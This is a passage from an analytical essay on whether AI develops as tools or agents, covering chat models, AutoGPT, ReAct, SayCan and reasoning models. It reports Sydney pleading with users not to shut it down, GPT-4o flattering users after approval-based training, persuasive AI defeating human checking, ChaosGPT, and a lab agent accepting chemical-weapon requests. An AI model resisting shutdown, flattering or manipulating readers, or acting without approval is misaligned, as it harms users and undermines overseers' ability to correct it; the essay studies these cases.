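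Branwen applied the same reasoning to what happens inside a network. A network can focus on some parts of its input more than others, which engineers call attention. It can compute for longer on hard problems, although its designers have to penalize each extra step or it will run for as long as possible on every problem. It can consult an external memory, a database or the internet. During training, software can choose which examples come next and how much to adjust the weights, and another program can design the network itself. Branwen expected each of these choices to work better than a rule the designers had fixed in advance.

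Some knowledge is hard to get without acting. Branwen's example is a robot arm learning to grip an object. A record of random movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a network trained on it would never learn how to grip. A robot that tries its best guess, learns from the result and tries again can gradually succeed. AlphaGo improved in a similar way by playing against itself, which produced positions that weren't in the human games it had trained on.

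Human records also have systematic gaps, because competent people avoid the worst mistakes. A Go program trained only on good players' games may respond badly to a strategy so poor that none of them would use it. These gaps are a safety problem for tools too. A medical program trained only on routine cases might give terrible advice about an unusual one, and the doctor reading it might not notice.

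Branwen acknowledged that systems with these extra choices are harder to build and may need much more computing power to train. They can need either more or less data. He still expected them to win eventually, as computers and datasets grew. The current essay calls reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", but the least bad way to learn to control something complex.

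### An agent can choose to behave like a tool

Branwen also gave what he called a trivial proof that an agent can always match or beat a tool. An agent can refrain from every action except communicating, and it is then a tool. Let *T* be the set of things a tool can do and *A* the set of things an agent can do. Since *A* contains everything in *T*, for any score *V*:

max {V(x) : x in A} ≥ max {V(x) : x in T}

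Adding options to a list can't make its best option worse. Branwen attached two conditions to this argument. The agent needs enough data to learn not to act where acting doesn't help. Where acting does help, it needs enough time to make up for what it lost by exploring. If an assistant wastes $500 learning to book taxis and then saves $1 a day, its savings exceed the loss only after 500 days.

The inequality is correct for the best behaviour available to each system, but training may not find that behaviour. Suppose one system has ten possible responses and another has those ten plus 990 actions. With 1,000 attempts, the first system can try each response 100 times, while the second can try each option only once. If the results are noisy, the first system may well make the better choice. More data would reduce this disadvantage, as Branwen's conditions allow. But an agent that learns from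 experience which payments to avoid has to make some of them, and some would lose too much money to be worth making for the sake of learning.

The result is also only as good as the score. If *V* measures something slightly different from what people want, a longer list of options gives the system more ways to raise *V* without helping anyone. For example, YouTube replaced a recommendation system that predicted which video a user would watch next with one that used reinforcement learning to account for later effects. In a 2019 talk, the lead researcher called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". That is good evidence that learning from consequences can raise the score a company cares about, but it doesn't show that viewers were better off.

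The proof also assumes that the world treats both systems alike. A hospital might give its patient records to a program that can only display answers, but withhold them from one that can send emails. The hospital would have no way to verify an assurance that the second program would not send any, so the tool might get more information than the agent because it cannot act.

Even when all the conditions hold, an agent may do no better than a tool, as Branwen noted. For example, if a question comes with everything needed to answer it, further actions may add nothing. The same reasoning would also apply to any other restriction. A company whose staff can spend money without approval can do everything a company with spending controls can do, yet most companies keep their controls. The proof doesn't show how large the gap is, so the case for agents has to rest on examples in which acting produced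 a large benefit.

### How much counts as an action

Many of Branwen's examples involve "actions" that Karnofsky would have allowed a tool to take. For example, when a network attends more closely to one part of a photograph, nothing happens outside the computer. Karnofsky even let his tool send queries to Google.

If every internal choice counts as agency, the forecast can hardly fail. Modern language models depend on attention, so even a model that had learned only to predict text, and could only print answers, would count as evidence for agents. Branwen goes further in a later note and counts learning by imitation as a form of reinforcement learning. He says there that the danger of a tool planning like an agent seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only to predict text. That observation is important, but if prediction also counts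 as reinforcement learning, no result could show that prediction alone was enough.

Branwen drew the category so widely because he saw no sharp boundary between a program and its environment. Google Maps only displays routes, but many drivers follow them, and this changes the traffic it has to predict. Drivers who each take the fastest route can even make everyone's journey slower. He added that Google presumably tests variations of the product to increase its use and revenue, so the system as a whole, including the company, works towards a goal. He called this whole system a "secret agent".

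This is a fair objection to Karnofsky's claim that Google Maps isn't trying to maximise anything, but a map still differs from a driverless car because the driver can ignore the map. A usable forecast has to distinguish four things a system might do: allocate its own computation, choose what to learn from, learn from the results of its actions, and act without approval. Branwen's evidence for internal choices, such as how to allocate computation, was already strong in 2016, but most of those choices don't turn a tool into an agent. His dispute with Karnofsky depends mainly on the last two.

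### Drexler's services and Barak's forklift

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that general-purpose agents offer no compelling value. He proposed that AI would develop as a growing collection of services, each performing a task such as translating a document or designing a part. One of these services would be developing new services. Together, all these services could eventually do everything a superintelligent agent could, without any single system having its own goals. Agents would be one kind of product among others, rather than the "necessary engine of progress".

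Drexler answered the bottleneck problem too, by distinguishing between people taking part in research, guiding it and monitoring it. He argued that the last two can happen outside the main loop. Suppose a board takes one day to approve a project that then runs for 179 days. The board accounts for 1/180 of the time, so its approval would not cap the speed-up until the project ran 180 times faster. Drexler therefore saw little competitive reason to hand strategic decisions to AI, even if AI took over the detailed ones. But his solution gives up human approval of each step. His argument was also about basic research on AI technology, and he recognised that systems acting in the outside world raise different concerns.

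On manipulative reports, he relied on the distinction between scoring a plan and scoring the message about it, but conceded that competition might still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing. He also accepted reinforcement learning and expected some services to be agents, so his position is less opposed to Branwen's than it first appears. In a later post, quoted in the forum comment *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he wrote that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

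A general system that displaced the specialised ones would be evidence against Drexler's view. Language models have partly done this, since the products that Staufer and colleagues surveyed mostly rely on the same few underlying models. So his expectation that developers would build broad ability by combining narrowly focused systems looks doubtful. His claim about goals could still hold, because a model can perform many services without pursuing one overall aim.

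In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak disagreed with the 2016 argument over where the intelligence comes from, but he did not dispute the economic argument. In replies to readers, he said that agents can be useful and that humans need not always stay in the loop. He compared a pretrained language model to a forklift, which supplies the strength while the driver decides where the load goes. The model could similarly supply intelligence to a person, or to a small program that turns it into an agent.

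Barak estimated that 99.9% of the computing power used to train models such as GPT-3.5 went into predicting text. He thought developers could not train a model for trillions of steps if it had to act and wait for a reward each time. He therefore expected most training to be prediction from fixed data, with reinforcement learning adapting the result to a particular use. This is a serious problem for Branwen's picture of a tool stuck with "its best guess on the static current dataset", because a huge collection of text records what millions of people learned by acting, and a model can learn from it without repeating their experiments.

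However, Barak's figure is a share of computing power, which doesn't measure ability. InstructGPT showed that a little further training can make people prefer a much smaller model to a larger one. The figure also describes the chat models of 2023, before developers put much more computing power into reinforcement learning for reasoning models. And if Barak is right, agents become easier to build, because most of the work is finished before anyone decides whether the system should act. One of his readers replied that a text predictor can very easily be turned into an agent and that competition encourages people to do so. Barak instead concluded that many agents could share the same source of intelligence. He therefore thought a world of many competing agents was more likely than one dominant agent, though not necessarily safer.

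### What later systems can test

These arguments lead to different predictions about what happens when developers change one thing and hold the rest constant.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Users drop approval as AI becomes faster and more reliable (Branwen) | People who may choose stop approving steps, first where mistakes are cheap, and get more useful work done | They keep approving steps despite large delays, with no law or rare disaster to explain it |
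| Access to outside resources improves answers (Branwen) | The same model answers better when it can choose its own searches or run programs | It does as well when someone supplies a fixed set of documents |
| Learning from the results of actions improves answers (Branwen) | A model improves after such training even when it can only print a reply | More prediction training at the same cost works equally well |
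| Specialised services with oversight outside the loop can keep up (Drexler) | They match general agents on cost and quality across long projects | General agents win because dividing up the work loses too much |
| Prediction supplies most of the intelligence (Barak) | Agents differ mainly because their pretrained models differ | Reinforcement learning produces large gains from the same pretrained model |

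## Chat models, 2020 to 2023: general ability without action

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. These systems came closer than anything before them to the general tool that Karnofsky had described. The same model could draft a letter, explain a tax rule and write a short program, but it only returned text. ChatGPT could give a traveller a sensible list of ways to reach the airport by nine, but the traveller still had to call the taxi.

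### How well chat models fit the 2012 description

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces a passage in which a tool generates information and displays it for a person to "consider, use and export or discard". Chat models fit this description closely. A user who dislikes an answer can add a condition and ask again, much as Karnofsky changed the settings in Google Maps. He also thought tool mode should be our default picture of general AI, and OpenAI released these models as programs that answered people. Within weeks of GPT-4's release, however, hobbyists were running chat models in a loop with programs such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI.

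The fit is much worse when we look at how the answer comes about. Karnofsky's tool scores the predicted outcomes of actions, whereas a language model scores tokens. The probability it gives to a whole answer is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn:

P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a chat model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the answer's probability is their product, 0.36. This measures how likely the text is to follow the question, not how well the plan would work. If most people online recommend the motorway, "take the motorway" may get a high probability even when the motorway is closed. Training on human rankings, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, raises the probability of answers that people prefer, but that probability still doesn't predict when the traveller will arrive. A chat model also normally picks one token at a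 time, without writing out several complete plans and comparing them.

Chat models gave useful advice without the separate listing and scoring steps that Karnofsky suspected were necessary for intelligence. The network may compare options internally to some extent, but a programmer can't simply print that comparison.

His claim about transparency therefore fails for these models. Google Maps can show the distances and traffic delays behind its choice of route. If the traveller asks ChatGPT why it recommended the train, it produces more text by the same method. The explanation may be right about trains and motorways, but nothing in the training guarantees that it describes the calculation that produced the first answer. Checking the advice against a timetable is still a real safeguard, but it doesn't show how the model produced that advice.

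### Ability arrived before agency

Contrary to Karnofsky's expectation, OpenAI's researchers got broad ability from text prediction without first working out how general intelligence works.

The result was at least as awkward for people who expected general AI to be an agent. Karnofsky's essay quotes an earlier piece by Yudkowsky, who argued that even an AI that only answered questions would need goals "in order to decide how to think". He said it would have to plan how to acquire knowledge and pick good answers out of an enormous number of possible ones. GPT-3's developers chose its training text and the training program adjusted its weights, so GPT-3 did not plan how to acquire its knowledge. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that a powerful search took place during training. But that search produced a system that could answer questions on thousands of subjects without first pursuing a goal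 in the world, and his argument had given little reason to expect such a system.

In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (April 2023), Ben West asked who had been right. JP Addison answered that both sides "were fairly wrong". He thought AI had become much more general than the tool camp would have predicted, yet remained "extremely non-agentic". This surprised him because he had expected so much general ability to require agency. His example was a model that could pass the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Testers at ARC Evals, a group that checks models for dangerous abilities, had to coax the same model through tasks that needed only rudimentary initiative.

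Addison is a little unfair to Karnofsky, who argued explicitly that a *general* tool was possible. The criticism applies better to Drexler, who expected broad ability to come from many specialised services. Addison was tempted to call the contest a draw, but after rereading the 2012 essay he decided that its narrow claim, that general AI need not be an agent, seemed to have predicted the world of 2023. He still expected agents to come later.

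Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thought the field was already clearly heading toward agents, and that people would have to coordinate to avoid building them. He said he would count himself very wrong if, in five years, the most general systems were still "basically autocomplete", could not take long series of actions without people in the loop, and could not learn as they went, provided that nobody had deliberately slowed the work on agents. The five years end in April 2028. His forecast is more useful than most of the thread because it excludes the case in which systems remain tools only because people agreed to stop building agents.

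Another participant, RobertM, rejected the question. He argued that if a system can make plans that steer events better than people can, it hardly matters whether anyone lets it act, because the danger is in the plans. This is Armstrong's earlier worry that people might carry out a bad plan that looks good. The argument has some force for a system far beyond human ability. But whether the models of 2023 could act mattered a great deal, because a person reading a bad plan from ChatGPT could often see that it was bad.

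The same question drew different replies on LessWrong, where one reader cited a story that Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, had used in 2017. Someone tells a machine to fill a cauldron, and the machine floods the room because adding water always slightly raises its estimate of the probability that the cauldron is full. The reader pointed out that ChatGPT normally interprets requests with common sense, and argued that if giving a general system an ordinary goal were so hard, GPT-4 should already have been making many absurdly literal mistakes, which it mostly wasn't. A second reader plausibly explained that a model that has learned to imitate human language has also learned what people mean by "fill the cauldron".

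This is good evidence against the idea that a capable machine will take its instructions literally. But a system can understand a request and still have been trained to do something else. The first reader granted that worries about deception and power-seeking remained. Another reply was that none of this would help if somebody trained a very capable planner that single-mindedly pursued one simple goal.

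### A predictor that can imitate agents

Some of this disagreement came from asking whether "the model" was an agent, when the model could write the words of almost any character. In September 2022 a writer using the name Janus proposed calling such models simulators. *Janus' simulators* (Alexander, 2023) summarises the idea that a language model predicts text and, in doing so, takes on whichever character fits the text. On this view, the model is not an agent with goals, a genie that follows orders or an oracle that seeks the truth.

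If a user asks GPT-3 to continue a story in which a thief tries to talk his way past a guard, the model writes clever lines for the thief, who has a goal and a plan, and equally clever lines for the guard, who wants to stop him. If the story calls for the thief to fail, the model writes that too. The same weights produce both characters, so it would be odd to attribute either one's goal to the network.

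Janus's account also gives a reason to expect less of the behaviour that people feared from oracles. An agent that valued accurate prediction might try to make the world more predictable. But a model's predictions never change the text it sees in pretraining, so pretraining never rewards it for influencing what comes next.

Yudkowsky objected that prediction can demand more than imitation. For example, a web page might list the number 8,633 followed by its two prime factors, 89 and 97. The page's writer could start with the factors and multiply them, but a model predicting the page sees 8,633 first and has to factor it, which is harder. With very large primes, multiplying is still easy but factoring becomes practically impossible. A predictor can therefore face harder problems than the people it predicts, and its ability is not limited to theirs.

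Defenders of the account reply that they have only ever claimed that the text develops step by step according to rules the model has learned, not that the network contains a working copy of each writer's mind. That answers part of the objection, but critics say the theory is then too broad, since it also fits a chess program, which works forward one move at a time. The best answer is that the two behave differently. A language model given half a page by a particular author will try to continue in that author's manner, mistakes included, whereas AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing itself, will look for the best move regardless of who played the first twenty.

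The account is most useful as a warning against treating a transcript as proof of what a model wants. If a chat model writes "I want to stay switched on", it may be continuing the words of a character who would say so. Alexander extends this to models trained with human feedback, which he describes as simulators fixed in the role of a helpful assistant. On that view, what ChatGPT says about itself is also part of the role. The words can still cause harm, because if a model imitates a thief and a scaffold runs the commands it writes, the theft is real. The account also fits ChatGPT less well than GPT-3, since ChatGPT's later training rewards it for how people react to its answers.

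### Does a tool have a reason to mislead?

Karnofsky expected tools to make mistakes but saw "no reason to expect intentional trickery". We can use chat models to test this, and to see how much harm AI can do when it affects the world only through people who read its output. That level of harm is the baseline for judging agents.

Evidence of intent would have to show that a model misleads because of what the falsehood will achieve. For example, the model might stop making a false statement once it no longer helped. A model can mislead without that aim. It may repeat a popular error because the error is a likely continuation of the text, or flatter people because its training rewarded flattery.

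The case that looked most like intent was Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in the 2023 discussion that many people had conversations in which Sydney tried to convince them not to shut it down. Avoiding shutdown is a standard example of an instrumental goal, which is a goal pursued because it helps achieve another. But people have written many stories in which a machine begs for its life, and a model that had taken on that role would produce the same pleas.

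One test would be to tell the chatbot that the user had no influence over Microsoft and check whether the pleading stopped. But a well-imitated character might stop for the same reason. Habryka's remark is a one-sentence recollection, so it can't settle the matter. It suggests that a chat model can produce manipulative text that nobody requested, which is bad for the person reading it, but it isn't good evidence of a goal that outlasted the conversation.

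### The flattering update of April 2025

We know much more about the cause of a later failure. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it had also supported delusions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

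OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. OpenAI rates the model's responses with several reward signals during reinforcement learning, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

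A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65. The flattering answer wins whenever the main signal has less than two-thirds of the weight.

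Here something selected reports for their effect on the reader, as Yudkowsky's 2012 argument required. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that pursues human approval "single-mindedly", but the model need not have had approval as an aim while it was answering, because training had already made the agreeable answer more likely. So Karnofsky may have been right that there was no intentional trickery, but a user who took the advice would still have been misled. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the case isn't a controlled experiment, and the company called its explanation an early assessment. The case is still the clearest of these in which a company traced misleading answers to training for approval.

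It also shows a weakness in relying on people to check a tool's output. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. It also did well on standard tests, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, whom the model was flattering.

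OpenAI was able to correct the mistake quickly, however. By Sunday 27 April it had seen the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. Karnofsky hoped tools would allow this sort of correction. But the model had already been available for several days in a product with 500 million weekly users, and the correction could not undo anything users had done on the faulty version's advice.

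Flattery was still a problem in 2026, when Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for it in conversations where people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. According to the passage Willison quotes, the classifier found flattery in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic was measuring its own product, but the results suggest that flattery is most common where users have no reference to check the answer against.

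### How persuasive a chat model can be

Sydney and GPT-4o produced text that their makers did not want. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well chat models can persuade when told to. They analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI, and rated the proposal again. Participants did not know which they had been talking to. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

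Ordinary people recruited online moved opinions by 4.7 points more than the non-political chat did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, managed 8.3 points after choosing the topics and doing an average of eight hours of paid research. The AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The gap narrowed but did not close after 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

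The AI's lead over the coached debaters came from its speed and the length of its messages. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead vanished, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing errors. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

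In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the comparison group, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. But when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, the AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

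These results show capability but not intent, because the researchers instructed every AI to persuade. They fit Karnofsky's warning that a tool would be dangerous in the wrong hands. But he pictured a tool that reports to the person it serves. In these conversations, the AI served whoever had set it up and sent a stranger a series of messages that nobody had approved. The stranger made the donation, but the AI did the fundraiser's job.

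The findings also matter for Karnofsky's main safeguard, in which a person reads a plan before anyone carries it out. A reader who can't tell true claims from false ones, and who is more easily persuaded when there are more claims, may approve a bad plan because the case for it is long. The experiments didn't test this directly, because participants were giving opinions on public policy. Someone about to spend their own money on a plan might check it much more carefully. Shorter reports might reduce the risk, since the AI lost its advantage when the researchers limited its messages, but they would also leave out facts the reader needs to judge the plan.

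## AutoGPT and BabyAGI: chat models run in a loop

Two weeks after GPT-4 came out, hobbyists began running it without reading each answer first. On 28 March 2023 Yohei Nakajima, who runs a venture capital firm, shared a design for an autonomous agent on Twitter. He soon released *babyagi*, a version cut down to 105 lines of code. Game designer Toran Bruce Richards created AutoGPT, which, according to Digital Trends' *What is Auto-GPT?*, appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March.

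AutoGPT and BabyAGI ran existing chat models in an agent loop, a repeated cycle in which the model names an action, the scaffold runs it, and the model reads the result. Fortune (2023) reported that BabyAGI could plan a campaign to gain Twitter followers and then carry it out, whereas GPT-4 alone would only return text. In practice, these agents rarely finished anything difficult.

### Earlier systems that let a language model act

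Researchers had been connecting language models to other software for over a year. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could write commands to search, follow a link, scroll or save a quotation, and its only memory of earlier steps was a written summary. The researchers taught it these commands by training it on about 6,000 recordings of people using the browser. They then had it produce 64 answers to each question and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. People preferred these answers to answers the human demonstrators wrote 56% of the time. WebGPT was still a tool by Karnofsky's standard, since he had allowed a tool to send queries to Google.

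Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, connected a language model to a kitchen robot. Their system, SayCan, is closer than any chat model to the program Karnofsky sketched in 2011, because it goes through a fixed list of skills and scores every one. The score multiplies two probabilities:

score = P(the skill is a useful next step) × P(the robot can do it from here)

The language model supplies the first probability, and a network trained by reinforcement learning supplies the second. If someone has spilled a drink, the language model might give "pick up the sponge" 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3. If no sponge is in view, the robot's chances of completing those skills might be 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying the probabilities gives scores of 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first.

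Ahn and colleagues judged SayCan's plans and actions separately. Over 101 instructions in a practice kitchen, it chose a correct plan 84% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time. It completed every instruction that needed only one skill, but on the long tasks it planned 73% correctly and completed 47%.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) got a language model to act without further training. Its prompts gave Google's PaLM a few worked examples in which a written thought led to an action and then to an observation of the result. A thought changes nothing outside the model, but it becomes part of the text the model reads before its next action.

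Their experiment tests Branwen's claim that access to outside resources improves answers, and it does so fairly well because the model stays the same. When PaLM could search Wikipedia, it judged 60.9% of factual claims correctly, against 56.3% when it could only reason. On questions that required combining several articles, searching lowered its score from 29.4% to 27.4%. Combining the two methods gave the best results, 64.6% and 35.1%. But PaLM reached 60.4% and 33.4% without searching when the researchers took the most common of 21 answers to each question. So acting helped, but only by a few points, and the researchers had deliberately kept the search function weak.

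ReAct did much better on a text-based household game, where it beat systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 percentage points. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed this kind of success mainly to how closely the worked examples resembled the test tasks. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could hurt performance. ReAct's success is therefore poor evidence that the model could plan, but ReAct gave programmers a format that was easy to copy.

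Companies were also giving language models access to tools. In February 2023 Meta's researchers published Toolformer, a model trained to insert calls to a calculator or a search engine into its own text. In March OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT use outside services.

### AutoGPT's loop on one small task

Grootendorst, in *Decoding Auto-GPT*, follows the program as it looks for a vegan chocolate recipe:

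1. **Goal.** The user asks for the recipe. GPT-4 turns the request into a role, "RecipeGPT", with a set of smaller goals.
2. **Plan.** AutoGPT sends GPT-4 these goals, a list of permitted commands and a summary of progress, which at this point is just "I was created". GPT-4 replies with its reasoning, a short plan and a criticism of that plan.
3. **Named action.** The same reply names one command from the list, a web search for popular recipes.
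4. **Execution.** AutoGPT finds the command in the reply and runs the search.
5. **Result.** AutoGPT saves the text it has found to a file.
6. **Memory.** AutoGPT converts the step into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, and stores this in a database so that it can find related steps later.
7. **Next step.** GPT-4 summarises what has happened so far. AutoGPT puts the summary into a new prompt, and GPT-4 names another command.

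The loop continues until GPT-4 outputs the "task complete" command or the user stops the program. *LLM-powered Autonomous Agents* (Weng, 2023) reproduces a list of 20 commands GPT-4 could use, including commands to delete files, run programs, start more GPT agents and post tweets.

BabyAGI was simpler. It used one request to the model to carry out the first task on a list, another to write new tasks based on the result, and a third to put the list in order. When the software company LangChain ran the program without outside functions, it produced a list of tasks but no concrete results, according to LangChain's *BabyAGI*.

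### The same model as tool and as agent

In its standard mode, AutoGPT displayed each command and waited for the user's approval. *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023) reproduces one such step, in which the user could type "y" to approve the command, "y -N" to approve the next N commands, or "n" to quit. A "continuous" mode removed approval altogether. GPT-4 did the same work in both modes and was always instructed to make decisions "without seeking user assistance". If the distinction depends on who executes the action, GPT-4 was a tool in standard mode and an agent in continuous mode, and the user chose the mode when starting the program.

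Karnofsky was therefore right that programmers can separate planning from execution. But because the two are so easy to separate, programmers can also join them with little work. AutoGPT was close to Tallinn's trivial "master" program, which Karnofsky had doubted people would want.

AutoGPT gained 44,000 stars on GitHub in a week, according to Xiao, and passed 100,000 on 21 April, according to Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain*. A star takes one click, so these numbers measure curiosity better than use. Still, Karnofsky had expected people to wait for evidence that a system was safe before letting it act. The instructions for *Auto-GPT* called continuous mode "potentially dangerous" and advised against it, but the developers included it anyway. In their defence, AutoGPT required the user's approval by default, and most mistakes would lose a user some money or a few files.

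In *On AutoGPT*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that keeping AI systems as non-agents could not work, because people would wrap code around them to turn them into agents. He thought it better for people to build agents from weak models immediately, so that they would meet problems gradually instead of suddenly facing a very capable agent. This is reasonable if people act on what they learn from small failures, but the same tinkering also teaches them how to build stronger agents.

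### Why these agents mostly failed

Agents like AutoGPT were not yet taking over work from tools in April 2023. Mowshowitz could find almost nothing that AutoGPT had accomplished. Some users said it was good at market research, but most of the successes were things GPT-4 or Bing could already do with a little more prompting.

They were also expensive. Xiao, whose own company sells AI software, assumed that each step used GPT-4's full context window of 8,000 tokens, with 6,400 input tokens at $0.03 per thousand and 1,600 output tokens at $0.06 per thousand. That is about $0.29 a step, or $14.40 for a small task of 50 steps. AutoGPT could not save a successful method as a reusable program, so a user who had paid this for a Christmas recipe would have to pay it again for a Thanksgiving one.

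Many users never got the recipe, and some reported that AutoGPT repeated itself all night. Yao and colleagues had already seen this problem in ReAct, where the model sometimes repeated its previous thoughts and actions and could not break out of the loop. They examined a sample of ReAct's failures by hand and attributed 47% to faulty reasoning, including these loops, and 23% to searches that returned nothing useful.

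Limited memory made this worse. AutoGPT's prompt gave GPT-4 a short-term memory limit of about 4,000 words, so older events survived only in files and summaries. If a summary left out a failed search, GPT-4 might try it again. Weng added that models struggled to change a plan after an unexpected error, and that they made so many formatting mistakes that much of the agents' code only interpreted their replies. The agents also had trouble with web pages, because the underlying code of many pages is messy and the agents could not see the page as a person does.

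Even a fairly reliable model will often fail at a long task, because errors accumulate. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the task, the chance of completing *n* steps is

P(success) = pⁿ

An agent with 95% reliability per step completes 20 steps about 36% of the time and Xiao's 50 steps about 8% of the time. At 99% reliability, those figures rise to about 82% and 60%. A small improvement in the model can therefore make a useless agent useful, which is one reason to be careful about dismissing agents based on the evidence from 2023.

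The formula assumes that steps succeed or fail independently and that nobody repairs a failure, but neither assumption is quite true. If AutoGPT wrote a false result into its notes, every later step that relied on those notes was more likely to fail. Error correction makes success more likely. Suppose an agent with 95% reliability per step notices four-fifths of its mistakes and gets one more try at each. Its effective reliability per step rises to 0.95 + (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95), or 98.8%, and its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to about 79%. SayCan lacked such correction because it had no reliable way to learn that a skill had failed. It planned all 21 requests involving drawers correctly but completed only a third of them.

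In 2023 the person approving each step was often the best available way to correct an agent's errors, because anyone could see when AutoGPT was repeating the same search. Branwen had predicted that people would prefer agents to tools unless the agents were considerably worse. The 2023 agents were considerably worse, so their failure is not evidence against his prediction.

On two tests from that year, agents did far worse than people. WebArena consists of tasks on working copies of websites such as shops and forums. People completed 78% of the tasks, while the best GPT-4 agent completed 14%. GAIA consists of questions that are simple for a person but require searching, reading files and combining information from them. People answered 92% correctly, compared with 15% for GPT-4 with plugins. The agents' scores are now out of date. By January 2025, OpenAI was reporting 58% on WebArena for an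 agent that worked from images of the screen.

### ChaosGPT

In April 2023 someone gave a copy of AutoGPT, a free program, the goals of causing chaos and destroying humanity, and named it ChaosGPT. It made no progress toward either goal. Its creator apparently just wanted to see what would happen, unlike the reckless builders Karnofsky had pictured, who would be racing rivals to power.

One such person is enough to show that a safety plan cannot depend on everyone's good sense, but is much weaker evidence of how much harm to expect. ChaosGPT used the same model that everyone else had, and that model could not reliably complete an ordinary office task, let alone a plan to kill people.

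Weng describes a chemistry experiment by Boiko and colleagues that is more worrying because the agent was better equipped. It could search the internet, run code and operate laboratory robots. The researchers made 11 requests for known chemical weapons. The agent accepted four and refused seven, five of them only after searching the web. When it accepted a request, it went on to consult documentation so that it could carry out the procedure, whereas a chat model would have given the user some text.

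### Would goals in English make agents safer?

ChaosGPT gave Seth Herd, who works on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), his first "visceral fear" of AI destroying humanity. But Herd (2023) argued in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* that agents like AutoGPT might make parts of alignment much easier. Users state goals in English, so nobody has to write a utility function. The agents also write their plans in English, so people can read them, which Herd called "incredibly easy interpretability".

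He didn't think it solved everything. People might choose a bad goal, and he gave "reducing suffering" as an example, presumably because killing everyone would achieve it. An agent might misinterpret its starting goal or lose track of it among the smaller goals it created. If the agent kept learning, its behaviour could drift, and training might give the underlying model goals of its own.

The usefulness of the English depends on whether it affects what the agent does. This is more plausible for AutoGPT than for a chat model explaining an answer it has already given, because AutoGPT writes its plans before it acts and its summaries feed into later steps. Yao and colleagues found that a person could change ReAct's behaviour by editing its thoughts. But *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* found that ReAct's performance did not come from interleaving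 thoughts with actions, or from what the thoughts contained. A written plan is therefore worth reading, but it may leave out much of what produced the action.

Herd reassessed his argument after OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. He was no longer sure that agents had changed the alignment landscape, though he still expected them to. He had predicted an internet full of such bots within a year, but progress had been slower. He thought this was because agents read web pages poorly and because models did not reason well step by step until developers trained them specifically to do so.

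He also changed his mind about the main safety advantage. He now thought it came from developers training language models to follow instructions as people intend them, and that an agent built from such a model can inherit this. That fits how chat models behave, since they seldom take requests absurdly literally. But the advantage comes from the training, so it could weaken if developers began to reward a model mainly for getting results.

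## Reasoning models: does learning to act make better answers?

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, came from a change in training, whereas AutoGPT turned a chat model into an agent by adding software. Developers use reinforcement learning to train a language model to work through a problem at length before it answers. A reasoning model can still be a tool, since it may only print a reply. It is therefore a direct test of Branwen's intelligence argument, which implies that learning from the results of actions improves answers even when a system only answers.

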